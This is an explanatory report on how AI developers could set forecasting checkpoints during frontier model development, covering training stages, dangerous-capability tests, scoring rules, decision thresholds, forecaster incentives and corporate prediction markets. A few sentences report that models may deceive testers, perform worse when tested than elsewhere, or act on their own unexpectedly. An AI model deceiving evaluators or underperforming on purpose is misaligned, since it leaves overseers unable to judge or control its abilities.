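# Forecasting checkpoints in the development of frontier AI models

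## How frontier models are developed and tested

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is among the most capable built so far. Companies develop these models in stages, and long before the last stage someone has to judge what the finished model will be able to do. A forecasting checkpoint is a set point in that process at which a person or team records such a judgement and ties it to a decision. They later score the judgement against what happened. For example, they might forecast that the next model will help a novice make a pathogen, and use that forecast to decide whether to start building stronger safeguards now.

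Engineers already use the word "checkpoint" for a full copy of a model, which they save at regular intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the small open model OLMo 2, saved a copy every 1,000 updates and set its software to resume from the latest one. From here on, a saved copy is a *snapshot*, the developer Anthropic's word for it, and a *checkpoint* is a point where someone records a forecast.

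### From the plan to the latest update

Frontier developers publish little about their training runs. The clearest account of the whole process is *Olmo 3* (2025), in which the Allen Institute for AI documented every stage of developing a much smaller model, also called Olmo 3. The largest version has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and its training would have cost about $2.75 million at market prices for chips. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI capabilities and risks. Frontier models go through the stages in much the same order as Olmo 3, though in practice the stages overlap.

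Development starts with a plan and a budget for compute, meaning processing power. The developer decides how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and how many chips the training run will use. The run draws on the developer's overall compute budget, which can be very large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. At this stage the developer has spent almost nothing on the model itself and can still change anything. The choice of data becomes the hardest to change later. If the developer filters dangerous biology out of the training data, the model may never learn it. Once the model has learned it, the developer has to rely on weaker remedies, such as "unlearning" techniques, whose effects do not always last.

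Before the final training run, developers train small models to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI counts these "derisking runs" separately from the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Still, developers have usually gathered a good deal of evidence about how a final run will go before they start it.

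That evidence is flawed because small models do no better than chance on some tests, and a chance-level score can't be used to predict how a larger model will do. The Olmo team faced this problem when it worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. To work around it, the team pooled related tasks, chose substitute measures that work for small models, and dropped tests with too much noise. Anyone who forecasts a dangerous skill from small runs faces the same problem, often with fewer tests to pool.

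The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For Olmo 3, it took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The main decision during pretraining is whether to carry on, stop or go back to an earlier snapshot. The developer can't recover the money already spent, but it can still change the data for the last stretch, as the Olmo team did when it moved to a mix rich in maths, code and question-answering. It can also tighten security around the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would want to copy.

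A snapshot's score can be far from the finished model's. *How2Everything* (2026) tested successive OLMo 2 snapshots on how-to procedures. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 2.6 at an early snapshot and 10.4 at the end of pretraining. Its score rose to 22.3 after midtraining, a short extra phase on selected data, and to 27.4 after post-training. The version with 1 billion parameters scored 1.6 at the end of pretraining, rose to 6.4 after midtraining, and fell slightly to 6.0 after post-training. The final score was about 2.6 times the pretraining score for the larger model and about 3.7 times for the smaller one, so no single correction factor would have predicted both.

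Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. Each attempt takes much less compute than pretraining, so developers make several and keep the best. The Olmo team spent about nine days on this stage. It said it ran so many variants because the theory is less developed, especially for reinforcement learning, so it had to find good settings by experiment. This makes forecasting harder because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. At this stage, the developer can still easily change what the model refuses to do and which variant goes forward.

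A company's own staff may then use the model for weeks before anyone outside does. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. It published the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports the developer's test results, six weeks later, on April 7. Staff often use the model for real work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits a later model with helping the company's engineers, during prerelease testing, to finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. By this stage the developer has spent nearly all the money needed for training, but it can still decide at little cost who on the staff gets access, what systems the model can reach and how closely someone watches it.

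At release, the developer decides who outside the company gets the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its skill at hacking and gave it only to partners for defensive work. On June 9, the company put a model of the same class on general sale as Fable 5, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same model, as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change who has access and what safeguards apply after release. If it publishes the weights, outsiders can copy and modify the model, and the company has far less control.

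Developers also keep updating models after release. The Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. These updates can add abilities that the tests at the first release did not measure.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or attacking a computer network on its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes three approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The least demanding is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe, which takes days. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers can check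 for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as laboratory technique. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The most demanding approach simulates a large part of an attack. Novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare success rates. The Forum doubts that such trials are feasible for every model because they cost so much.

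A low test score is weak evidence of low ability unless the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training they use to do this. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation, testers usually measure full ability after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, running automated biology tests on several snapshots and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards against harmful requests. It reported the highest score on each test.

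Developers compare test scores with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for these thresholds and which protections must be in place if a model reaches one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of them and commitments on elicitation in seven.

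### Why testing alone leaves a gap

This testing gives developers little warning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmarks may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. The informative results therefore arrive near the end of training, when the developer has already paid for pretraining and can no longer filter its data.

Safeguards can take months to build. Nine weeks passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5, though some of that time presumably went into the newer model itself. Even then, Anthropic set the safeguards conservatively to release both safely and quickly, and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. This is only one case, but it gives a rough idea of how long safeguards take. The important comparison is between a forecast's lead time, which is the time between the forecast and the event,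 and the time a safeguard takes to build. If a test shows that a model is already dangerous, the lead time is zero.

Internal use leaves even less time for testing. Some risks, such as misuse by people with few resources, become serious only after wide release, but others can become serious earlier. The Frontier Model Forum lists models that might act on their own in unexpected ways, models that might deceive their testers, and models whose weights a sophisticated adversary might steal during training. Tests for these risks come too late if they finish just before release. Anthropic staff, for example, had already been working with Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch.

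A model can fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released next year, even if its weights don't change. In a small example of this effect, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 an RNA sequence design task with two hours of tool use, then repeated it with 24 hours, twice the token allowance and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Sonnet 5 did better on every measure the second time.

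On one virology task, the same model scored 0.79, just below the 0.80 mark for notable capability. Limits on access to outside databases had blocked three subtasks. Anthropic did not treat the shortfall as meaningful, which seems right, because under a strict 0.80 cutoff the result could have depended on how many requests a database accepted that day. This is one reason for a safety buffer, a margin between measured ability and the threshold that also allows for progress before the next test.

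Some weaknesses of testing remain even with more effort. Results before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". In experiments, some models have also performed worse when tested than in other settings. A forecast of a test score is subject to all of these weaknesses. Forecasting real harm avoids some of them, but makes it much harder to agree afterwards on whether the forecast was right.

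### Early forecasts and late ones

Early forecasts leave developers more options but rest on less information. While a developer is still planning a run, a forecaster can use past models, small trial runs and the intended amount of compute as evidence. If the forecast is worrying, the developer can filter the data, shrink the run or start work on safeguards months ahead. By the end of pretraining, the forecaster can measure the model itself, but it is too late to filter the pretraining data, and the main uncertainty is what post-training will add. At release, the forecaster has full test results but must still predict what better elicitation, later updates and use by millions of people will bring out. The changes still open to the developer are mostly to access and filters.

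Governments face a version of the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but if governments wait for better evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

How certain a forecast needs to be depends on the consequences of acting on it and being wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 fell short of its higher biological threshold, which covers models that could stand in for rare experts in developing new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company acknowledges some uncertainty about this judgment and says it kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5. This precaution took little extra effort because the safeguards already existed. A developer with the same doubt but no safeguards would have had to delay the release or accept the risk. Even a rough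 forecast some months earlier could have spared it that choice, if someone had acted on it.

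## The parts of a forecasting checkpoint

Suppose a developer is planning a new model and has to decide whether to start building stronger biological safeguards. Someone on the staff thinks there is a 20% chance that the finished model will need them. To turn this opinion into a checkpoint, the developer has to write it down in a form that it can act on now and check later. With invented details, the result might look like this:

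| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the finished model score at least 0.80 on a named virology test? |
| Resolution rule | Use the best of five attempts by a version without safeguards, with 24 hours of tool use. The testing team reports by March 1. If outside software fails, the team repeats the test once. |
| Forecaster | Three people outside the team that trains the model |
| Forecast | 20% |
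| Record | A dated file, lodged with an outsider before training starts |
| Decision | Start building the safeguard if the forecast is above 10% |
| Score | The squared error, worked out once the result is in |

The meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain value by influencing decisions. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), a note on using weather forecasts, starts from this point. Much of the theory behind checkpoints comes from weather forecasting, where people make thousands of predictions and usually learn the answer within days. AI developers make far fewer predictions, which causes problems later.

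### Questions that can be settled

Nobody can score a forecast on "Will the model be dangerous?" because two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about the answer. The online post *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to write forecasting questions about whether developers would keep their safety commitments, but many of the commitments were too vague. In its framework at the time, Anthropic promised security that would make it "unlikely" for non-state attackers to steal model weights, but did not define "unlikely" or specify who would judge it.

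The post also proposes a more precise version of one of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model would cross it if an expert used the model to develop a new threat that a panel rated as comparable to the most dangerous known agents, while a matched expert without the model failed in the same time. This gives the panel something definite to judge. But no one should run that experiment, so a developer would have to use harmless substitutes and argue about how well they represent real threats.

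The question should also specify how much effort the testers will put in. Without a time limit, a forecast of Claude Sonnet 5's score on the RNA design task could have been right for one run and wrong for the other. The rule should also cover accidents, such as the blocked databases that may have kept the same model just below the cutoff in virology. It should specify beforehand whether to repeat such a test or void the question, so that nobody can choose the more convenient option afterwards.

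Questions about real harm need even more detail. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators use forecasts to trigger oversight. Each question must specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the population covered, and the model's causal role. In his example, OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards, and the question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029. The model's help must have been a necessary or substantial factor, and investigators could still argue for years about whether it was.

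A question about a test score is much easier to settle, but the score is only an indirect measure of danger. A sensible compromise is to ask both whether the model will reach a given score and whether a named panel will judge that it has crossed the threshold. If a forecaster gives 70% to the first and 10% to the second, the developer learns that she considers the test a poor measure of danger.

A forecaster can also give an interval for the score, such as an 80% chance that it will fall between 0.60 and 0.85. This is more useful than a yes-or-no forecast when the developer hasn't yet settled on a cutoff. To discourage uselessly wide intervals, the developer can grade the forecast with the interval score, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) recommends. The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty for missing, so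 lower is better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the result falls outside. If the model scores 0.90, the forecaster's interval score is 0.25 for the width plus 0.50 for the miss, or 0.75 in all.

### How to score a probability

The most common score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

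Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better for the Brier score too. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If *p* is the forecast probability of the event, the score is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. These scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The same 20% forecast scores −1.61 if the event happens and −0.22 if it doesn't.

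Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't change the last term, which depends only on what she believes. The term before it is zero if she reports that belief and positive otherwise. If she believes 20% and reports 20%, her expected score is 0.16. If she reports 5% to sound reassuring, her expected score is 0.1825, which is worse.

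Her expected logarithmic score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at the maximum, where *p* equals *q*. If she believes the probability is 20%, reporting 20% gives an expected score of −0.50, and reporting 5% gives −0.64.

Statisticians call a score strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected result only by reporting what she believes. Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test, including the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery warn against. It gives the forecaster the probability she assigned to what happened. If she believes an event has a 20% chance and reports a probability of *p*, her expected score is 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), or 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which is highest when she reports zero. A developer that used this score would reward its staff for reporting a zero probability for every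 danger they thought unlikely.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. If a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave it exactly zero gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and her average stays there however well she forecasts later. That penalty is harsh, but for severe risks the logarithmic score seems better than one that barely distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast.

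Average scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions. A developer that asks itself mostly easy questions will score well. Weather forecasters deal with this by measuring improvement over a simple reference, such as the historical frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery note that the usual formula for this improvement is generally not proper, although the gain from gaming it becomes negligible as forecasts accumulate. When there are few forecasts, publishing the forecaster's score and the reference score side by side is safer.

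### When a forecast should change a decision

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for turning a probability into a decision. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it for a user who can pay a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L*. If the user prepares, the expense is *C* whatever happens. If the user doesn't prepare, the average expense is *pL*. The user should therefore prepare when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

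*p* > *C*/*L*.

If a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10, the threshold for building it is 1/10, or 10%. At a forecast of 20%, the expected loss without it is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. That is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer should build it, even though it will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

Low thresholds are common. Richardson cites ratios of *C* to *L* of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for treating winter roads. A developer would find its own ratio much harder to estimate, because it has to put numbers on a delayed launch and on a harm such as an epidemic. Often a rough number is enough. If a $20 million safeguard would prevent $20 billion of harm, the threshold is 0.1%, and the safeguard is worth buying whether the probability of harm is 5% or 20%.

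In the formula, *L* is only the loss that the safeguard would prevent. If the safeguard stops only half of the harm in the first example, *L* falls to 5, the threshold rises to 20%, and acting and not acting become equally good choices. Richardson also notes that the model assumes the user cares only about average expense over the long run. After a catastrophe there may be no long run, which is a reason to act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*.

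People also have to act on the warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add to the model a compliance rate, the probability that someone takes protective action after a warning. If staff act on half of all warnings, the expected cost at a 20% forecast is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so the developer loses half the benefit of the forecast. Low thresholds carry this risk because, at a 20% forecast, four out of five projects to build safeguards will look like false alarms, and a manager who has seen four of them may ignore the next warning. Developers can reduce this risk by writing the decision into the checkpoint before anyone knows the forecast.

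The simple rule also doesn't account for the time it takes to build the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard takes six months to build and the forecast comes five months before release. If the developer starts at once and releases on schedule, the model is unprotected for a month. In the worst case, an attacker gets all the help he needs in that month. The developer has spent 1 on the safeguard and still faces the expected loss of 2, for a total of 3, compared with 2 if it had done nothing.

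The developer can close the gap by delaying the release for a month. Let *d* be the loss from that delay. If the developer always delays, its total loss is 1 + *d*, which is less than the expected loss of 2 from an unprotected release only if *d* is less than 1. If a reliable test at the end of the fifth month will show whether the model has the dangerous ability, the developer needs to delay only 20% of the time. Its expected loss is then 1 + 0.2*d*, which is less than 2 as long as *d* is less than 5.

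With such a test, the developer could also wait for the result before building the safeguard. Waiting has a 20% chance of leading to the full six-month delay plus the cost of the safeguard, so it costs 0.2 × (1 + 6*d*) on average. This is the cheapest plan if *d*, the cost of a month's delay, is less than 0.8. Above that, the developer should start building based on the forecast. Forecasts are therefore worth most to developers for whom delay is expensive, and a forecast made one month earlier would have avoided any delay.

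The probability threshold at which a developer would act also affects which score suits it. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, while the logarithmic score gives extra weight to those near either end. By their formula, the logarithmic score weights a threshold of 1% about 25 times as heavily as one of 50%. A developer that would act on a 1% chance of disaster therefore has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

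### How many forecasts it takes to judge a forecaster

If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a series of dangerous abilities when the true rate is 40%, she is understating the risk by half. The developer would like to find this out quickly, but that is difficult because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes, by chance, see more events than she predicted.

A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a good forecaster and to ask for an 80% chance of catching the bad one. For a one-sided test, which looks only for understated risk, the usual approximation for the number of independent forecasts is

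*n* ≈ [(1.645√(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842√(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.4 − 0.2)]² ≈ 29.

So it takes about 30 forecasts. An exact calculation gives 35, because the number of events has to be a whole number. If 35 forecasts of 20% are accurate, seven events will happen on average, and the developer should become suspicious at 12. If the true rate is 40%, the developer will see 12 or more about 80% of the time.

Few developers release major models nearly this often. Anthropic released at least five in 2026, counting updates. With one forecast for each, a verdict would take six or seven years, and by then the models and probably the forecaster would have changed. After one year and five forecasts, the developer would need to see four events to meet the 5% standard, and would catch the bad forecaster only about 9% of the time.

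Ten questions about the same model provide less information than ten independent questions because their answers can be correlated. If post-training goes better than expected, for example, the model may beat the forecasts on all ten tests. With a correlation of 0.5 between the answers, the ten questions provide about as much information as two independent ones. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. A developer would need roughly 800 forecasts to tell a true rate of 2% from a stated rate of 1%.

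Abaluck suggests practising on things that happen more often, such as release dates, benchmark scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. Developers could also pool their forecasts. This would show fairly soon whether someone is overconfident in general. But a good record on release dates doesn't establish that someone is good at predicting weapons risks, so a developer should leave a wide margin around any forecast of a severe harm.

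### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that the forecaster cares only about her score, but employees usually care about other things too. Suppose an employee believes that the probability is 20% and knows that any forecast above 10% will start a project that could delay the launch and her bonus. If she reports 9%, her expected Brier score gets worse by (0.20 − 0.09)², or about 0.012. If the company pays $1,000 per point, she can expect to lose only about $12 by lying.

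*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of someone who misreports the demand for a product to steer research money towards her own division, and develops scoring rules that can offset such a motive. To set the payments, though, the company has to know roughly how much the forecaster stands to gain. In a fast-growing AI company, a few weeks' delay could be worth a great deal to someone who owns shares, so it is easier to ask a forecaster who has less to gain.

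Outside forecasters are the obvious choice, and panels of them already have a record of predictions about AI, but they know less about the model than the developer's staff. To address this, Abaluck proposes giving AI forecasters read-only access to every developer's code, training runs and research notes, inside secure systems that release only the probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators. He would use several AI models from different sources and keep their identities secret from the developers. He thinks developers could pilot the scheme but have too little incentive to run it themselves. It would also be hard to set up. Developers could still hide information, so he proposes audits and heavy penalties for concealment. A more modest option is to show a few outsiders the training plan and the results of small runs under a confidentiality agreement, and ask for their forecast before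 they hear the staff's.

Staff may also control the outcome they are forecasting. A team that has predicted a low score can stop trying early, choose weaker tools or postpone the test until after the deadline. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from the people who develop it, and making clear who is accountable for decisions based on the results. For a checkpoint, this means one group forecasts, another runs the test, and neither reports to the manager responsible for the launch. In a small company, the same vice-president may oversee both groups and the launch manager, which leaves the groups with little real independence.

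After a surprise, people tend to remember having been less sure than they were, and a company may prefer to publish only its successes. A sealed record deals with both problems. Before training starts, the developer saves the question, the resolution rule, the probability, the reasons and the planned decision in a file. It then publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone who later sees the file can recompute the code, which will be different if the developer has changed the file. The developer should also give an outsider a list of all its open questions, because it could otherwise seal twenty forecasts and reveal only the three best.

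### Prediction markets inside three companies

Despite these conflicts of interest, some companies have used prediction markets to collect forecasts from large numbers of their staff. In these markets, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, traders collectively think the event has about a 20% chance.

The best evidence comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, who studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate that they call Firm X. Their earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), has more detail:

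| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | A hand-picked group |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as deadlines and user numbers | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | Economic data, commodity prices and politics |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
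| Rewards | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Lottery for $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
| Squared error compared with in-house experts | About a quarter lower | About a quarter lower | 8–9% lower |

The comparisons differ in quality. Ford had an official sales forecaster whose predictions mattered for ordering parts, so the market there was tested against a serious benchmark. At Google and Firm X, the researchers inferred the experts' forecasts from the ranges or cutoffs the experts chose when setting up the markets, and the experts may have put less effort into those. On the other hand, the Ford result rests on only 78 forecasts, for six car models over 13 weeks, and even a one-quarter improvement was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.104).

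Google's traders were too optimistic, overpricing contracts on the best outcome for the company by about ten percentage points on average. The bias was largest, at about 24 points, for questions about whether projects would finish on time. For product quality and demand, the researchers could not distinguish it from chance. Employees were therefore most optimistic about the things most under their control. This is a concern for AI developers, whose safety forecasts often depend on whether a safeguard will be ready by a certain date.

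People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. They might have been trying to impress management, or they might have believed the project would succeed. The researchers found some evidence that the overconfidence was honest, since optimism went up for a day or so when Google's share price rose. New employees were also more optimistic than longer-serving ones. Experienced software engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but were not on the project, tended to bet against the optimists and made better returns. By the end of the period the optimism had largely disappeared, as people learned and less successful traders dropped out.

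Ford's markets on car features had no such chance to improve. Traders overrated ideas that had lukewarm support among employees, and none of those ideas reached the required level of interest in focus groups. After about two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that the contracts paid out according to the final market price instead of the focus group results. Traders were then predicting one another's behavior and no longer had an outside result to learn from.

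The results support asking a wide group of knowledgeable staff at an AI developer, especially those just outside the project. But Google's markets had hundreds of questions, many of which resolved within a quarter, and a developer forecasting a few dangerous abilities a year can't count on traders learning as quickly. Secrecy is another obstacle. Google left some confidential projects out of its markets, and avoided goals closely tied to its share price to avoid creating inside information. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google has nevertheless started a new internal market since then.

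Management may dislike accurate forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers closed or restricted an internal prediction market after it predicted trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle. The researchers suggest several possible motives, including that executives may not want a clear early measure of their own performance. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many companies left their markets alone after bad news. Still, a developer that means to use forecasts for safety should decide beforehand who can stop the forecasting, and should probably require the board's consent.

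### Forecasts that change what happens

Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders in its internal prediction market had given the goal very poor odds each time. At a company meeting, a senior manager joked about the lack of "brown-nosing" and announced that the company had changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire that quarter. Anyone who had repeated the old odds would have been wrong, partly because those odds had embarrassed management into making these changes.

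Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to measure this effect by randomly choosing which goals got a market. They gave up after calculating that Google had too few suitable goals to detect any plausible effect, and an AI developer would have far fewer.

A safety forecast is supposed to help prevent the harm it predicts. If a warning leads to a safeguard and the safeguard works, the harm doesn't happen, and the forecaster gets a bad score for a useful warning. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simplified Covid example. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% leads to distancing and no outbreak, while a forecast of 50% or less leads to no distancing and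 an outbreak, so no forecast can be correct.

Other forecasts cause what they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, whose readers withdraw their money if the forecast frightens them. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. But a forecaster who wants a good Brier score, where lower is better, would rather announce 10% or 90%, with an expected score of 0.09, than 60%, with an expected score of 0.24, so she has a reason to care what happens to the bank. A published forecast that a rival is about to reach some ability could work similarly, by making everyone hurry.

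Oesterheld and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally stop rewarding complete honesty when a forecast can influence the outcome. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecast was often more than 5 to 10% away from the truth. For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design scores that bring the best report as close as desired to an honest one, provided that the forecast has only limited influence on the outcome. They show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, which is a good reason to use yes-or-no questions at checkpoints.

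The most practical remedy is to make the forecast conditional. The forecaster gives one probability of misuse for a release with the new safeguard and another for a release without it. In the Covid example, she can correctly predict an outbreak without distancing and none with it. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action named in the condition. Conditional forecasts can still mislead if a hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. If a developer tends to skip the safeguard when it privately knows that a model is weak, releases without safeguards will look safer than they are. The condition should therefore specify the model's ability as well as the developer's action.

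But only one of the conditions can come true. If the developer builds the safeguard, nobody finds out what would have happened without it, and half the forecast goes unscored. Abaluck's question about GPT-7 has this weakness, since it applies only if OpenAI leaves out the enhanced safeguards. A forecaster can also improve her score by lying about the option that won't be tested. Suppose a developer will adopt whichever of two safeguard plans has the better forecast, and she believes that plan A has a 60% chance of working and plan B has a 5% chance. If she reports this honestly, the developer chooses A, and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If she claims that A has no chance, the developer chooses B and never tests her claim about A. She can confidently predict that B will fail, so her expected score improves to 0.0475.

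Theorists have found a few ways out:

- **Choose partly at random.** *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a proof that honesty pays again if every option has some chance of being chosen and the scores are adjusted for that chance. A forecast about an option chosen 5% of the time would count twenty times as much. This is fine for harmless choices, such as which of two monitoring tools to try first. No one should release a dangerous model without safeguards one time in twenty to keep the forecasters honest.
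- **Make forecasters compete.** *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that a decision-maker can avoid the problem by using several forecasters whose rewards depend on one another. In the example, a rival who knew that plan A was better could profit by contradicting the lie. A developer would need at least two well-informed forecasters who don't collude.
- **Forecast something observable under every option.** *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a stand-in for each option's consequences, so that the score doesn't depend on what the decision-maker does.

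A forecaster can lose points when a developer responds to her forecast by adding safeguards. The easiest remedy for developers is to test a version of the model without safeguards before release and score the forecast against that version. A filter that blocks dangerous requests from the public doesn't change what this version can do, but filtering the training data does. A forecast made before training should therefore state which data the model will learn from, and the developer should void the question if it changes that data in response to the forecast.

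## Forecasts made before a training run

Before training starts, a developer usually forecasts a model's abilities in two steps. It first uses the results of smaller runs and the planned amount of compute to predict the new model's loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text. It then uses the predicted loss to predict the model's score on a test. The first step works well, but the second is much less reliable. The second step also matters more for safety, because capability thresholds describe what a model can do rather than its loss.

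### From compute to loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Pretraining loss is the average loss per token over text that the model didn't train on. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and at 1.8, about 17%.

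Loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Researchers describe the curve with a formula called a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

- *L* is the loss the developer wants to predict.
- *C* is the compute for the training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications that chips perform. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²² FLOPs.
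- *E* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. No model can be sure what name a novelist will give the next character.
- *A* sets the size of the remaining, reducible loss, and α sets how fast it shrinks.

The developer fits *E*, *A* and α to its small runs, then enters the planned run's compute into the formula to predict its loss. The reducible loss falls slowly as compute increases, but regularly enough to forecast. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A thousand times as much multiplies it by 0.71, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

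Marin, an open project to train language models, has tested such forecasts in public. Its Delphi models all follow one recipe, at compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run, and the actual loss came within 0.2% of the forecast.

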